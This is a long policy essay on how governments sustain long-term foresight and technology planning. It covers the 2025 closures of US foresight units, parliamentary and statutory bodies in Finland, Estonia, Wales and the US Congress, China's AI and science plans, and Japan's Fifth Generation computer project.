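The office was tiny, costing $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). The office's influence depended on how close its director was to each defense secretary, and secretaries could also change its direction. When Ashton Carter chose James Baker to succeed Marshall in 2015, press reports at the time linked the choice to Carter's wish for more work on near-term threats.

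On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo closing the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), civilian staff were to move to other jobs in the department, military staff were to return to their services, and contracting officials were to end every contract the office had awarded. The memo gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

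The Pentagon said it closed the office to focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges and keep the department accountable and efficient. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had spent years investigating the office, called it wasteful and ineffective and put the saving at more than $20 million a year, as quoted in Lubin (2025), *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*. Five weeks before the closure, he had asked Hegseth for information on the net assessments the office had produced since 2007. Records could show whether the office had been producing them, which was part of his complaint.

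Defenders answered by citing the office's record on China. Andrew Krepinevich, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), argued that the office's analysts had recognised China's intention to overturn the American-led order several decades before most of the Pentagon did. If he is right, the office probably repaid its costs many times over. But Krepinevich had worked there, and so many of the studies are secret that outsiders cannot count the warnings that proved wrong or work out how often the office was right.

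Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee, called the closure shortsighted. The former Pentagon strategist Thomas Mahnken thought it odd to lose an office that had helped leaders through the Cold War at a time that looked so similar. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, expected the Pentagon to turn towards short-term priorities and to get worse at analysing Chinese strategy. Someone could agree with these critics and still accept all of Grassley's complaints about contracts, if they wanted the Pentagon to have a better office doing the same job.

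Hegseth seems to have come to a similar position. According to the *Office of Net Assessment* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, he restored the office with a smaller budget. The article cites a *Washington Post* report of 24 October 2025, whose headline called the office restored and downgraded. The report appeared seven months after a memo asked for a rebuilding plan within 30 days.

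The Department of Defense's official list of its most senior posts, which runs to August 2026, records that Hegseth abolished the office and the director's post by administrative action. It shows no director after Baker and no restoration of the office. This is compatible with the newspaper report that the office was restored, because a downgraded office could have a head too junior to appear on the list. The office most likely came back smaller and further from the secretary, though the evidence for this is a single newspaper report. Even so, the department lost the office's staff and contracts for months, and a new director would have had to rebuild much of its expertise.

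### Global Trends

The Strategic Futures Group was the long-range analysis unit of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a report published every four or five years from 1997 that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. Unlike the Pentagon's net assessments, these reports were public, so other governments, companies and universities could use them and anyone could compare them with later events. The 2021 edition set out five scenarios for 2040.

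On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that its director, Tulsi Gabbard, would cut the organisation by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI 2025). The cuts included closing the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the *Global Trends* reports. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and found that it broke professional standards of analysis. According to the fact sheet, the draft served a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

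Saving money seems to have had little to do with cutting the Strategic Futures Group. The fact sheet gives expected savings of $7 million to $40 million each for four of the other bodies that Gabbard was shrinking or closing, but none for this group.

The charge about standards is more serious. American intelligence agencies have written rules that require analysts to explain their sources and uncertainty and to keep their judgements independent of political considerations. The group's staff would have broken these rules if they had slanted the draft to promote policies they favoured, but not if they had only disagreed with the president's priorities. The rules exist partly to protect analysts who do so. The fact sheet does not name a standard or quote the draft, so nobody outside can tell which happened.

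Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, republished on QOSHE, former senior intelligence analyst Paul Pillar accused Gabbard of censorship and noted that earlier editions had identified the possibility of a global pandemic and increased migration.

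The pandemic warnings show that the analysis was good, but they are weaker evidence that it made a difference. In research done during COVID-19, the School of International Futures found that many foresight exercises had named pandemics as a key issue and that governments had failed to act on the warnings or keep paying attention to them. The United States lost a source of such warnings when the group closed, though how much that matters depends on whether anyone would have acted on them. When the president put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force in October 2026, the director's office had been without its long-range unit for more than a year.

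### What keeps a unit going

GO-Science commissioned the School to study how governments sustain foresight. The School looked at Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Its researchers read the literature, interviewed people in and around these governments and held a workshop with experienced practitioners. They sorted their findings into four groups of features.

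| Group | Features that the School found helpful |
|---|---|
| Culture and behaviour | Involve policymakers in the work, support short-term decisions with a long-term view, share ownership |
| Processes | Produce a small number of regular set pieces, use several methods, use every lever of government, including legislation |
| Structures | Keep a central unit in or near the heart of government, build capacity in departments, involve parliaments, courts and auditors |
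| People | Keep skills in-house, train the next generation, have visible and consistent champions |

No country had all of these, and the School thought that none would be enough alone. A government can start with whichever group is weakest, because the features support each other. For example, if departments lack trained people, a central unit will publish reports that nobody there knows how to use.

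The United States was the only one of the eight without a central foresight unit. The School attributed this to the size of the American government, where units inside departments and agencies play this role. Two different officials closed two of the best-known units within six months of each other, although in theory this arrangement should make foresight harder to abolish, since no single order can close every unit.

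The advice about champions also looks more doubtful after 2025. The Office of Net Assessment had about as visible and consistent a champion as any foresight unit has had, since Marshall ran it for 41 years under presidents of both parties. His reputation protected the office while he was there but did less for his successor, and an office whose standing depends on one person is vulnerable when that person retires. The School does say that champions are only sometimes critical, and it also recommends building a wider group of trained people.

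The study describes what durable systems have in common better than it shows what made them durable. The School chose countries that already built foresight into policymaking and did not compare them with countries where foresight had collapsed, which might share the same features. Many of its informants work in foresight, as does the School itself, so they may be inclined to favor it. A follow-up that looked at units that were shut down, including the British and American ones, would be a better test.

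### Simulation at the centre of government

In September 2026 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, proposed AI-run simulation at the centre of government. The obvious attraction is speed, since the first British AI scenarios quickly went out of date. AI agents could test a draft policy against hundreds of possible futures in a day, while ministers were still debating it. This would be valuable to a foresight unit whose work usually arrives too late.

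Someone has to specify a simulation's rules, such as how many firms will automate if wages rise by 5% or how a rival government will respond to export controls. Specialists disagree about these rules, and running a model a thousand times with one set only shows what follows from that set. Staff could partly address this by varying the rules as well as the starting conditions, and by publishing both so that other departments could see which assumption produced a result.

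Simulation would do little for a unit whose readers don't want its conclusions. Gabbard's team already had a finished draft of *Global Trends* when it rejected the report. A minister who dislikes what a simulation implies for a favourite policy can ask for different assumptions, and staff who run the model for that minister may find it hard to refuse.

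## Foresight bodies that answer to parliaments or rest on statute

A minister who can close a foresight office by memo cannot use one to close a parliamentary committee or an office required by law. Several countries protect part of their long-term work in this way. In some, parliament owns the body and pays its staff. In others, a statute creates the body or requires someone to publish a long-term report at fixed intervals. Either way, ending the work normally takes a vote that the public can see.

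Bodies with this protection have less influence on policy. Staff in a prime minister's office can talk to officials while they are drafting a policy, whereas a parliamentary body often sees it only once the government has settled it. Ministers can also more easily ignore a report they didn't ask for.

### Finland

Finland set up its system in 1993, during the worst recession in its history. Once in each electoral term, the prime minister chooses a theme, and the government sends parliament a Report on the Future that sets out long-term prospects and the government's aims. The Committee for the Future, which has 17 members of parliament, then drafts parliament's reply. Most Finnish committees deal with one field of policy, but this one has the prime minister as its counterpart. According to the Parliament of Finland's page on the *Committee for the Future*, the exchange lets both sides spot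 important issues while all the options are still open.

Between reports, the Committee runs its own studies and sends opinions to other committees. It began as a temporary body, and parliament made it permanent in 2000. It chooses its own subjects, so a government cannot steer it away from awkward ones.

The Committee has little influence over laws, however, because unlike other committees it does not usually handle legislation (*Agenda 2030 Reports and Future Reports in the parliamentary term 2015–2018*, 2018). No bill has to wait for its opinion, so a minister loses little by disregarding it. Parliament's reply to the government's report can also have less effect if the report arrives in the government's last year, when the ministers receiving the reply are about to leave. The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future (2011) proposed that governments deliver the report early in their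 term, so that parliament has time to consider its reply thoroughly.

The third part of Finland's foresight system is Sitra, an innovation fund founded in 1967 that answers to parliament. Sitra and the prime minister's office coordinate a national network of foresight organisations. Sitra is funded mainly by returns on its own capital, so its budget is much harder to cut than that of a unit that needs a new grant every year. The Finnish government recently cut a research programme in the prime minister's office to save money, but Sitra does not depend on that office's budget.

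The best evidence of the system's influence is in climate policy. According to an evaluation by futures researcher Markku Wilenius, a 2009 government report set Finland's first long-term target for cutting emissions and used scenarios to explore cuts of at least 80%. Finland's 2015 climate act wrote an 80% cut by 2050 into law. The report probably helped, since it had already set out what such a cut would involve, but EU leaders had adopted a similar goal in 2009, and Finland might well have followed them without the report.

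*Preparedness* (2024), from the Sustainable Governance Indicators project, which scores 30 rich countries, gives Finland 9 out of 10 for foresight capacity, the joint highest score. Yet the assessors could not tell whether the foresight unit in the prime minister's office had changed how ministries work. They also found that government plans tended to follow a single expected path and left little room for alternatives, which scenarios are supposed to prevent. The score seems to reflect whether a country has foresight institutions more than whether they get results.

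Djakonoff, Chua and Febriastati, who were preparing a course on foresight in Finland and Singapore, found the same gap between foresight and decisions in both countries. They partly blame the people involved, a fairly small group with similar backgrounds who often collect information from their own surroundings. As trainers, the three have an interest in finding that officials need more training, but the country assessors, who have no such interest, also found that foresight had little effect on decisions.

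### Estonia's Foresight Centre

Estonia took inspiration from Finland but wrote the arrangement into law. In its original form, the *Foresight Act* (2016) of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, places the Foresight Centre within parliament's administration, gives it its own line in parliament's budget and makes it independent in its work.

The act also protects the Centre from members of parliament. A five-member council approves the Centre's work plan and must agree before anyone can hire or dismiss the Centre's head. A parliamentary committee appoints one member and picks the business organisation that appoints another. The president, the university rectors and the Academy of Sciences appoint one each. Council members may not sit in parliament or the government. However, whoever appoints a member can recall that member before the four-year term ends, which weakens this protection.

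The Estonian act's definition of foresight includes a rare requirement to check later whether scenarios are coming true and adjust them where necessary. The Estonian Centre does go back to its earlier work, according to the country assessors. In Britain, GO-Science made a useful comparison of its 2023 scenarios with events, but it was not required to do so.

They were less impressed with the Centre's effect on government. It has only an implicit link to the executive, and long-term planning lags partly because successive governments have struggled to agree even on short-term goals.

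The same act abolished the Estonian Development Fund, which had its own statute and had done foresight work before the Centre existed. Parliament moved €200,000 of the fund's 2016 money to its own administration to pay for foresight. A statute protects a body from ministers, but a parliamentary majority can replace that statute.

### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* obliges Welsh public bodies, including the government itself, to set objectives that serve seven long-term goals and to take account of people not yet born. It also requires ministers to publish a report on future trends within a year of each election. The Act's commissioner acts as a guardian for future generations, mostly by giving advice, encouraging good practice, doing research and publishing a full assessment before each election.

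The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the act, is to review how well a public body is protecting future generations, demand information and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it is satisfied there is good reason not to or decides on an alternative course of action. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must publish its reasons. The exception for alternative action is so wide that the duty amounts to a duty to explain. Derek Walker, commissioner since 2023, told the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, that public bodies must respond to his recommendations but do not have to carry them out.

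Commissioners have used their power to conduct reviews only twice, as the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee found in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, conducted both, on public purchasing and on the Welsh government's own use of the act. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, thought it unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything.

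Funding helps explain why there have been so few reviews. The office gets about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion, and ministers set that budget. Reviews cost extra. Howe's office could save for them, but a change in accounting rules has since stopped the commissioner from holding reserves. The commissioner may need to investigate the Welsh government, which also controls the money for an investigation.

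Evidence on the act's effects comes mainly from people who work with it. Wales's Auditor General concluded in 2025 that it was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but was not driving the system-wide change lawmakers intended. Some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports more favourable figures. *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh government, gives responses from 50 public bodies to a 2025 report with 50 recommendations. They had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. Because bodies could adopt recommendations that matched their existing plans, the percentages overstate the commissioner's influence by an unknown amount. The previous government rejected the proposal that would have restricted its budget most directly, which was to reserve a growing share of spending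 for preventing problems.

The Senedd committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, and letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, has promised to review the act. Stronger powers could put the post itself at risk. Researchers told the committee about Israel's commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation and whose post disappeared after a single term.

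### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. One senator complained that committees often had to take advice on a scientific programme from the people who would spend the money. OTA's job was to give early warning of a technology's likely benefits and harms, but it had no power to delay anything. Congress later closed it.

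On paper, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was better protected than any of the European bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policies and appointed a director for up to six years. The director sat on the board without a vote. A committee chair could request a study alone or on behalf of the committee's senior opposition member or a majority of its members. The board could also order one, as could the director after consulting the board. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, and an advisory council of outside specialists could review its findings.

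Its reports compared options and deliberately avoided recommending one. Over 23 years OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings.

Republicans won control of both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress was an obvious place to start. Their main argument against OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, said Congress's other research agencies could do the same work, though he also praised OTA's staff. Critics added that its studies arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Some conservatives thought OTA was biased, especially after it cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

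Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who later attacked the Office of Net Assessment, defended OTA, arguing that without it Congress would have to rely on organisations with a stake in the programmes they were describing. Other Republicans backed a plan to move a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service, but the plan failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

Closing OTA saved little, since its last full budget was $21.3 million. A Democratic subcommittee chairman had already complained about duplication in 1979, and the office had stayed open. The difference in 1995 was that Republicans controlled the House. Democrats had controlled it for OTA's whole existence until then, so no House Republican had ever ordered a study as a committee chair. OTA's equally divided board gave Republicans a say in how it worked, but many in the new majority had little reason to think of the office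 as theirs.

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which created the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1995, House leaders appointed nobody to the board, and Congress stopped funding the office. The law still provides for a director, a board and an advisory council, although the office has had no staff for three decades. Reopening it would take an appropriation and some appointments.

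The work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) went mostly to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began in 2002 with a trial study of biometric technology at the border. It set up a dedicated science team in 2019 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. Congress directed this work largely through the reports that accompany spending bills and never gave GAO specific statutory authority to assess technology, so GAO's assessment work has less legal protection than OTA had.

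In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), which is sympathetic to reviving the OTA. GAO's head warned that the cut would mean 63% fewer staff and less investment in science and technology. Congress kept the budget roughly level that November.

Attempts to revive OTA have lost support. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out. That year, an expert panel that Congress had commissioned did not evaluate the option of bringing OTA back, because Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive it. A bill to modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors in the House in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in 2021–2022 and 11 in 2023–2024, even though AI chatbots were spreading across the country by then. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again.

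### What the law could and could not guarantee

Laws have been fairly good at getting reports published. New Zealand's Public Service Act of 2020 requires government departments to publish a briefing on long-term risks and opportunities at least every three years, and to write it independently of ministers. In 2022, the US Congress similarly ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. Such duties are easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a report has come out. Most Welsh public bodies meet their reporting duties, but local councils told the Senedd committee that people often ignore the results.

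A law that requires a reply to a report can make it more likely that somebody reads it closely, though the reply can be polite and change nothing. Finland requires replies through its parliament, and Wales does so through published explanations.

Funding is harder to protect, because a body that depends on an annual vote can lose its money while its statute stays in force. Sitra's endowment is the best safeguard among these cases. A government could copy it by endowing a foresight body once, when long-term thinking is popular, but a later parliament could still change the law and take the capital back.

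### Work on AI in 2025 and 2026

None of these bodies has made AI its main subject. The Welsh commissioner lists AI as one focus within a mission on the economy, but the main results in the 2026 briefing concern wages, food, town planning, preventive spending and climate change. The next full report is due in 2029, and Britain's AI scenarios needed replacing in less time than that.

In 2025, Finland's Committee for the Future published a study of how humanoid robots could affect society up to the 2040s. Its researchers used AI and a method for assessing possible technological breakthroughs that the Committee had also used in 2014. Reusing the method lets the Committee compare its earlier expectations with what has happened since.

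GAO published a two-page explainer on AI agents in September 2025, one of a series of quick briefings for members of Congress. It has also started an annual report on technologies that could be disruptive within ten years. The short briefings partly address the old complaint that OTA's studies could take 18 months or more. But two pages are too few to compare the effects of several policies in detail, as OTA's reports of 100 to 300 pages could.

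## Long-range state plans for technology

A long-range state plan commits a government to one future, such as one in which the country makes its own advanced chips by 2030, while foresight offices and parliamentary committees can present several futures without committing it to any. Planners may start by comparing scenarios, but eventually they have to choose one and start spending. A mistaken plan can waste a decade of research budgets, whereas a mistaken scenario wastes the time people spent on it.

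China has the most extensive system of such plans, and AI has been one of its main subjects since 2017.

### How China's plans fit together

China's fifteen-year science and technology plans extend furthest ahead. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes the plan launched in January 2006, which aimed to make China an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and a world leader in science and technology by 2050. The next plan covers 2021 to 2035. The government had not published it by mid-2022, which makes it hard for outsiders to check progress.

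China's five-year plan covers the whole economy. The Communist Party's Central Committee approves general guidelines in the autumn before the plan begins, and the National People's Congress, the national legislature, approves a longer outline the following March. Officials carry out this outline through thousands of more detailed plans, issued over the next five years at the central, provincial, and city or county levels (Heilmann and Melton, *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, 2013).

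In 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for science and innovation. CSET's translation, *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation*, shows that officials based it on both the new five-year plan and the fifteen-year plan. Ministries then write their own programmes. For example, the industry ministry's three-year plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, includes figures for measuring progress. Provinces submit their plans to the central planners, who check them against the national one. Every March, the central planners also report to the legislature on the past year and propose targets for the next.

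China's five-year plans contain binding targets, which the government requires its own departments and localities to meet, and indicative (or anticipatory) targets, which are results it expects and tries to encourage, mostly by influencing companies. Binding targets first appeared in the 2006–2010 plan, mainly for the environment, land use and public services. The Party uses plan targets when it judges local leaders, so missing a binding pollution target can harm a mayor's career more than a shortage of AI start-ups, which is easier to blame on the market.

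Until recently, a mixture of written rules and custom governed China's national development planning. In March 2026 China adopted a law on the subject. China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that the law requires monitoring, a mid-term evaluation and a final evaluation. If an evaluation shows that a five-year plan needs changing, the State Council can propose an amendment, which needs approval from the Central Committee and then from the legislature's standing committee.

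### The 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan for AI with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The figures in the table come from DigiChina's full translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

| Year | Main aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
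| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Besides setting goals, the State Council created a committee of advisers and an office in the science ministry to run the plan, and it told departments to draw up yearly schedules. It asked for annual and mid-course assessments, and for the plan to be changed as the technology developed. It set no overall budget and expected public money to attract private investment.

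By 2025 China was to have an initial set of AI laws and ethical norms and be able to assess and control AI security risks. Officials were to build an early-warning system, develop methods for testing AI products, hold people accountable at each stage from design to use, and prepare for emergencies involving AI. In the near term they were to focus on AI's effect on jobs.

Only the industrial goals had numerical targets, so officials could claim to have met the safety goals with almost any set of rules. China introduced binding regulations before the deadline, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes and public chatbots in 2023.

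### AI in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030

China's current five-year plan is the first since chatbots became popular and since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to the country. The draft mentions AI 52 times, compared with 11 in the previous plan, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, promises high-performance AI chips and the software to run them, studies of whether to build very large computing clusters, and more efficient ways of training models. An "AI+" programme is to spread AI through the economy, for example in diagnosis at local clinics, control of the power grid and workplace safety inspections.

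None of this appears among the plan's 20 headline targets. The eight binding targets cover schooling, the environment, food and energy. The three innovation targets are not binding: research and development (R&D) spending should grow by more than 7% a year, valuable patents should rise from 16 to over 22 per 10,000 people, and core digital industries should grow from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP. China's R&D spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, so its growth could slow considerably and still meet the first target.

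The best-known AI target belongs to the separate AI+ programme. The Star describes it as integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The State Council's August 2025 wording referred to the spread of smart devices and AI agents, so what counts toward the target is largely open to dispute.

Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone of China's 15th Five-Year Plan on AI surprisingly subdued, given that Chinese developers were behind seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models that March. This may be because the emphasis has changed. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one concentrates on using it. The government promises to explore routes to general AI, but without setting a date or committing money.

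The safety provisions are broader than before. The government wants to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also intends to strengthen security assessments and the registration of algorithms, and to support research on making AI's decisions interpretable. But the only dangers it names in this part of the plan are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It does not mention AI helping people make weapons, or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily rein them in. At the same annual meetings, though, Qi Xiangdong, a political adviser and the chairman of a cybersecurity company, warned that AI could escape human control.

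*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes general language as sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is reasonable if ministries fill in the details. For example, somebody has to decide what an early-warning system should warn about, and no binding target requires any department to do so.

### South Korea, Japan and Denmark

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the science minister to write a national AI plan every three years and submit it to a committee chaired by the president. The plan must cover training, investment, safety and the effects of AI on work and education. A new president can rewrite the plan but can't abolish the requirement without changing the law. The National Assembly votes on the budget separately each year.

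The South Korean law also directly requires companies that develop the systems trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce the risks. These duties apply even if the minister's plan is late or vague, whereas many of the safety commitments in China's five-year plan depend on later rules.

Japan's AI law of 2025 also requires a national plan but does not say how often the government must replace it. The cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025 and intended to revise it every year for the time being. Annual revision suits AI better than a three-year cycle, but a later cabinet could drop the practice without breaking the law.

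Denmark's ten-year defence agreement shows how a democracy can commit money to a long-term plan. In June 2023, parties with a large majority in parliament agreed on defence spending for 2024 to 2033, adding about 143 billion kroner (roughly $21 billion) to existing budgets. Parliament still passes an annual budget, but by convention the parties that sign such an agreement stick to it even if the government changes, and each can veto attempts to amend it.

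The Danish parties agreed on total defence spending first and left most decisions about equipment to later agreements. This let them adjust quickly. They added money in 2024, and in February 2025 the government and its partners created a further fund of 50 billion kroner for 2025 and 2026. Denmark has nothing comparable for AI, and its agreements on digital technology run for only a few years. Defence is also easier to plan this way because most parties agree that the country needs it.

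### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In April 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry started a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations were defined by their hardware: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very large numbers of components. Planners wanted the fifth to reason, with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The machines would also hold conversations in ordinary language and translate documents. An early proposal described a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

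The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo and staffed it largely with engineers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. It divided the work into stages of three, four and three years and spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million.

The project did fairly well against its technical specifications. Its researchers built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, wrote an operating system for them, and reached roughly the lower end of their target range for reasoning speed. They also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But the machines could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and companies did not want them. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the ministry was offering the project's software free to anyone.

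Two developments ruined the plan. First, ordinary chips improved so quickly that by the late 1980s standard workstations could run much of the same software at a fraction of the price. The planners could have anticipated this, since chips had been improving steadily for well over a decade.

The second problem was harder to foresee. The Japanese planners had chosen an approach based on logic, in which experts wrote down knowledge as rules and computers reasoned from them. Speech recognition and translation eventually worked because computers learned from large amounts of data. IBM researchers were already using statistics to recognise speech in the 1970s, but in 1982 few specialists would have predicted that this approach would work better than logic, so a panel of leading experts would probably have endorsed the Japanese plan.

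The Japanese plan alarmed other governments enough that they copied it. Britain started its £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, and the Pentagon began a programme that it expected to cost about $1 billion. The plan did limited damage in Japan because it was small. IBM alone was spending several billion dollars a year on research and development, and the companies that lent engineers to the Japanese institute kept developing conventional computers. A national AI plan that steers most of a country's computing power towards one approach would be much riskier.

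### Whether China met its targets

China's record looks much better when judged only by whether it met its numerical targets. The fifteen-year plan that began in 2006 had four main ones for 2020.

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure when the plan ended |
|---|---|
| R&D spending at 2.5% of GDP | 2.4% in 2020 |
| At least 60% of economic growth from scientific and technical progress | 59.5% in 2019 |
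| Dependence on foreign technology at 30% or less | 31.2% in 2016, when the government stopped using the measure |
| Top five in the world for patents and for citations of scientific papers | Third for patents filed in America, Europe and Japan (2018), second for citations |

R&D spending was the only target China missed in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, according to IGCC (2022), a research institute at the University of California. The gap was 0.1% of GDP, or about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). China later made up the shortfall, and spending reached 2.8% of GDP by 2025, though by then its five-year plans set a growth rate for R&D spending instead of a share of GDP.

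Some of the successes are doubtful. The measure of foreign dependence compared spending on imported technology with domestic R&D, so it could fall because Chinese companies spent more on research, even if they bought no less foreign technology. Although the measure improved, China's payments for foreign intellectual property rose from $6.6 billion in 2006 to $37.8 billion in 2020, while its income from its own intellectual property reached only $8.5 billion.

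The AI milestones are easier still to meet, because the "core AI industry" has no agreed definition. Estimates of its size in 2024 ranged from about 600 billion to over 900 billion yuan, depending on which businesses analysts included. All were well above the State Council's 2025 target of 400 billion. In March 2026 China's top economic planner projected more than 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output by 2030, the same figure the State Council had set in 2017.

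### Whether the plans caused the results

Hitting a target doesn't show that the plan caused the result. China's economy and research spending were growing fast anyway, and we can't observe how they would have grown without five-year plans. Naughton (2013) made a similar complaint in *The Return of Planning in China*, a reply to Heilmann and Melton. He praised their account of planning's revival but wanted them to clarify which instruments planners used and how these affected development.

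Economists have made more progress by studying particular policies. One was a Chinese tax cut intended to encourage research. Companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on R&D, 3% for large firms, could pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to show that many companies reported spending just enough to qualify. Chen and colleagues estimated that about 24% of reported R&D was other expenses that firms had relabelled. The policy increased real research, but official spending figures overstate the increase.

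Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li (2022) studied Made in China 2025, China's 2015 industrial plan, using data on publicly listed manufacturers. The firms that the plan targeted received more innovation subsidies, but the study found little statistical evidence that they then became more productive or profitable, spent more on R&D or obtained more patents. The study may have been too early to detect slow effects, and it leaves out unlisted firms, including many start-ups.

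China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding as a strategic industry, and heavy subsidies followed. To measure their effect, Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur modeled how shipyards decide to open, invest, produce and close, fitted the model to data on yards worldwide, and compared results with and without the subsidies. They found that the policy greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market. It also drew in many inefficient yards that later stood idle, and the researchers judged the subsidies for new yards wasteful. These estimates depend on the model being right about what shipyards would have done without subsidies.

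The type of technology also seems to matter. The fifteen-year plan included 16 very large engineering programmes. Those for Earth observation satellites, human spaceflight and passenger aircraft made clear progress. Each had a specific goal, and its main customers were state bodies or state-owned firms. The chip programmes were much less successful. China's trade deficit in chips more than doubled after 2005, although this is partly because it assembles so many electronics for export.

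AI resembles chips more than spaceflight, because thousands of private firms and customers decide what succeeds. In November 2017, soon after the AI plan came out, China's science ministry chose companies to lead particular fields, including Alibaba for smart cities and Baidu for self-driving cars. Alibaba's biggest success in AI has since been its Qwen language models. DeepSeek, which did more than any other company to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, did not exist in 2017 and grew out of a hedge fund. The plan may still have helped both companies by encouraging universities to train AI specialists and local governments to pay for computing centres. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress would have happened without it.

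### Lock-in and rolling revision

Critics of long-range plans argue that they turn early guesses into commitments. Once a ministry has chosen a technology, laboratories hire people who know it, universities teach it and officials stake their careers on it. All of them have reasons to report progress. The Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes hard to control by the time its problems are clear, usually concerns private interests, but under a state plan the government also becomes an interest that resists changing course.

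Heilmann and Melton reply that modern Chinese planning avoids the rigidity of Soviet-style planning because officials keep revising it. They point to local experiments that feed into national plans, mid-course evaluations and regular reviews by senior leaders. The first mid-term evaluation, an internal review in 2003, led to substantial changes in the design of the next five-year plan, including the new binding targets.

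AI policy offers some support for this view. The State Council published its AI+ programme in August 2025, without waiting for the next five-year plan, and planners then copied much of its language into that plan. The government had noticed that AI was ready for wide use and changed its priorities. But the 2003 review mainly improved the following plan, and five years would be a very long wait for AI. The 2017 plan concentrated on areas such as swarm intelligence and autonomous machines, and private companies moved first into large language models.

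Revision also depends on honest reviews. The State Council must get approval from the Party leadership before it sends evaluation reports to the legislature. In a Brookings collection published before the planning law was adopted, Changhao Wei, a specialist in Chinese legislation, worried that this requirement could remove candid analysis (Czin and Pearson (2026), in *What to look out for at this year’s meeting of China’s legislature*). The Party may still receive franker versions in private, but independent experts would not be able to check them.

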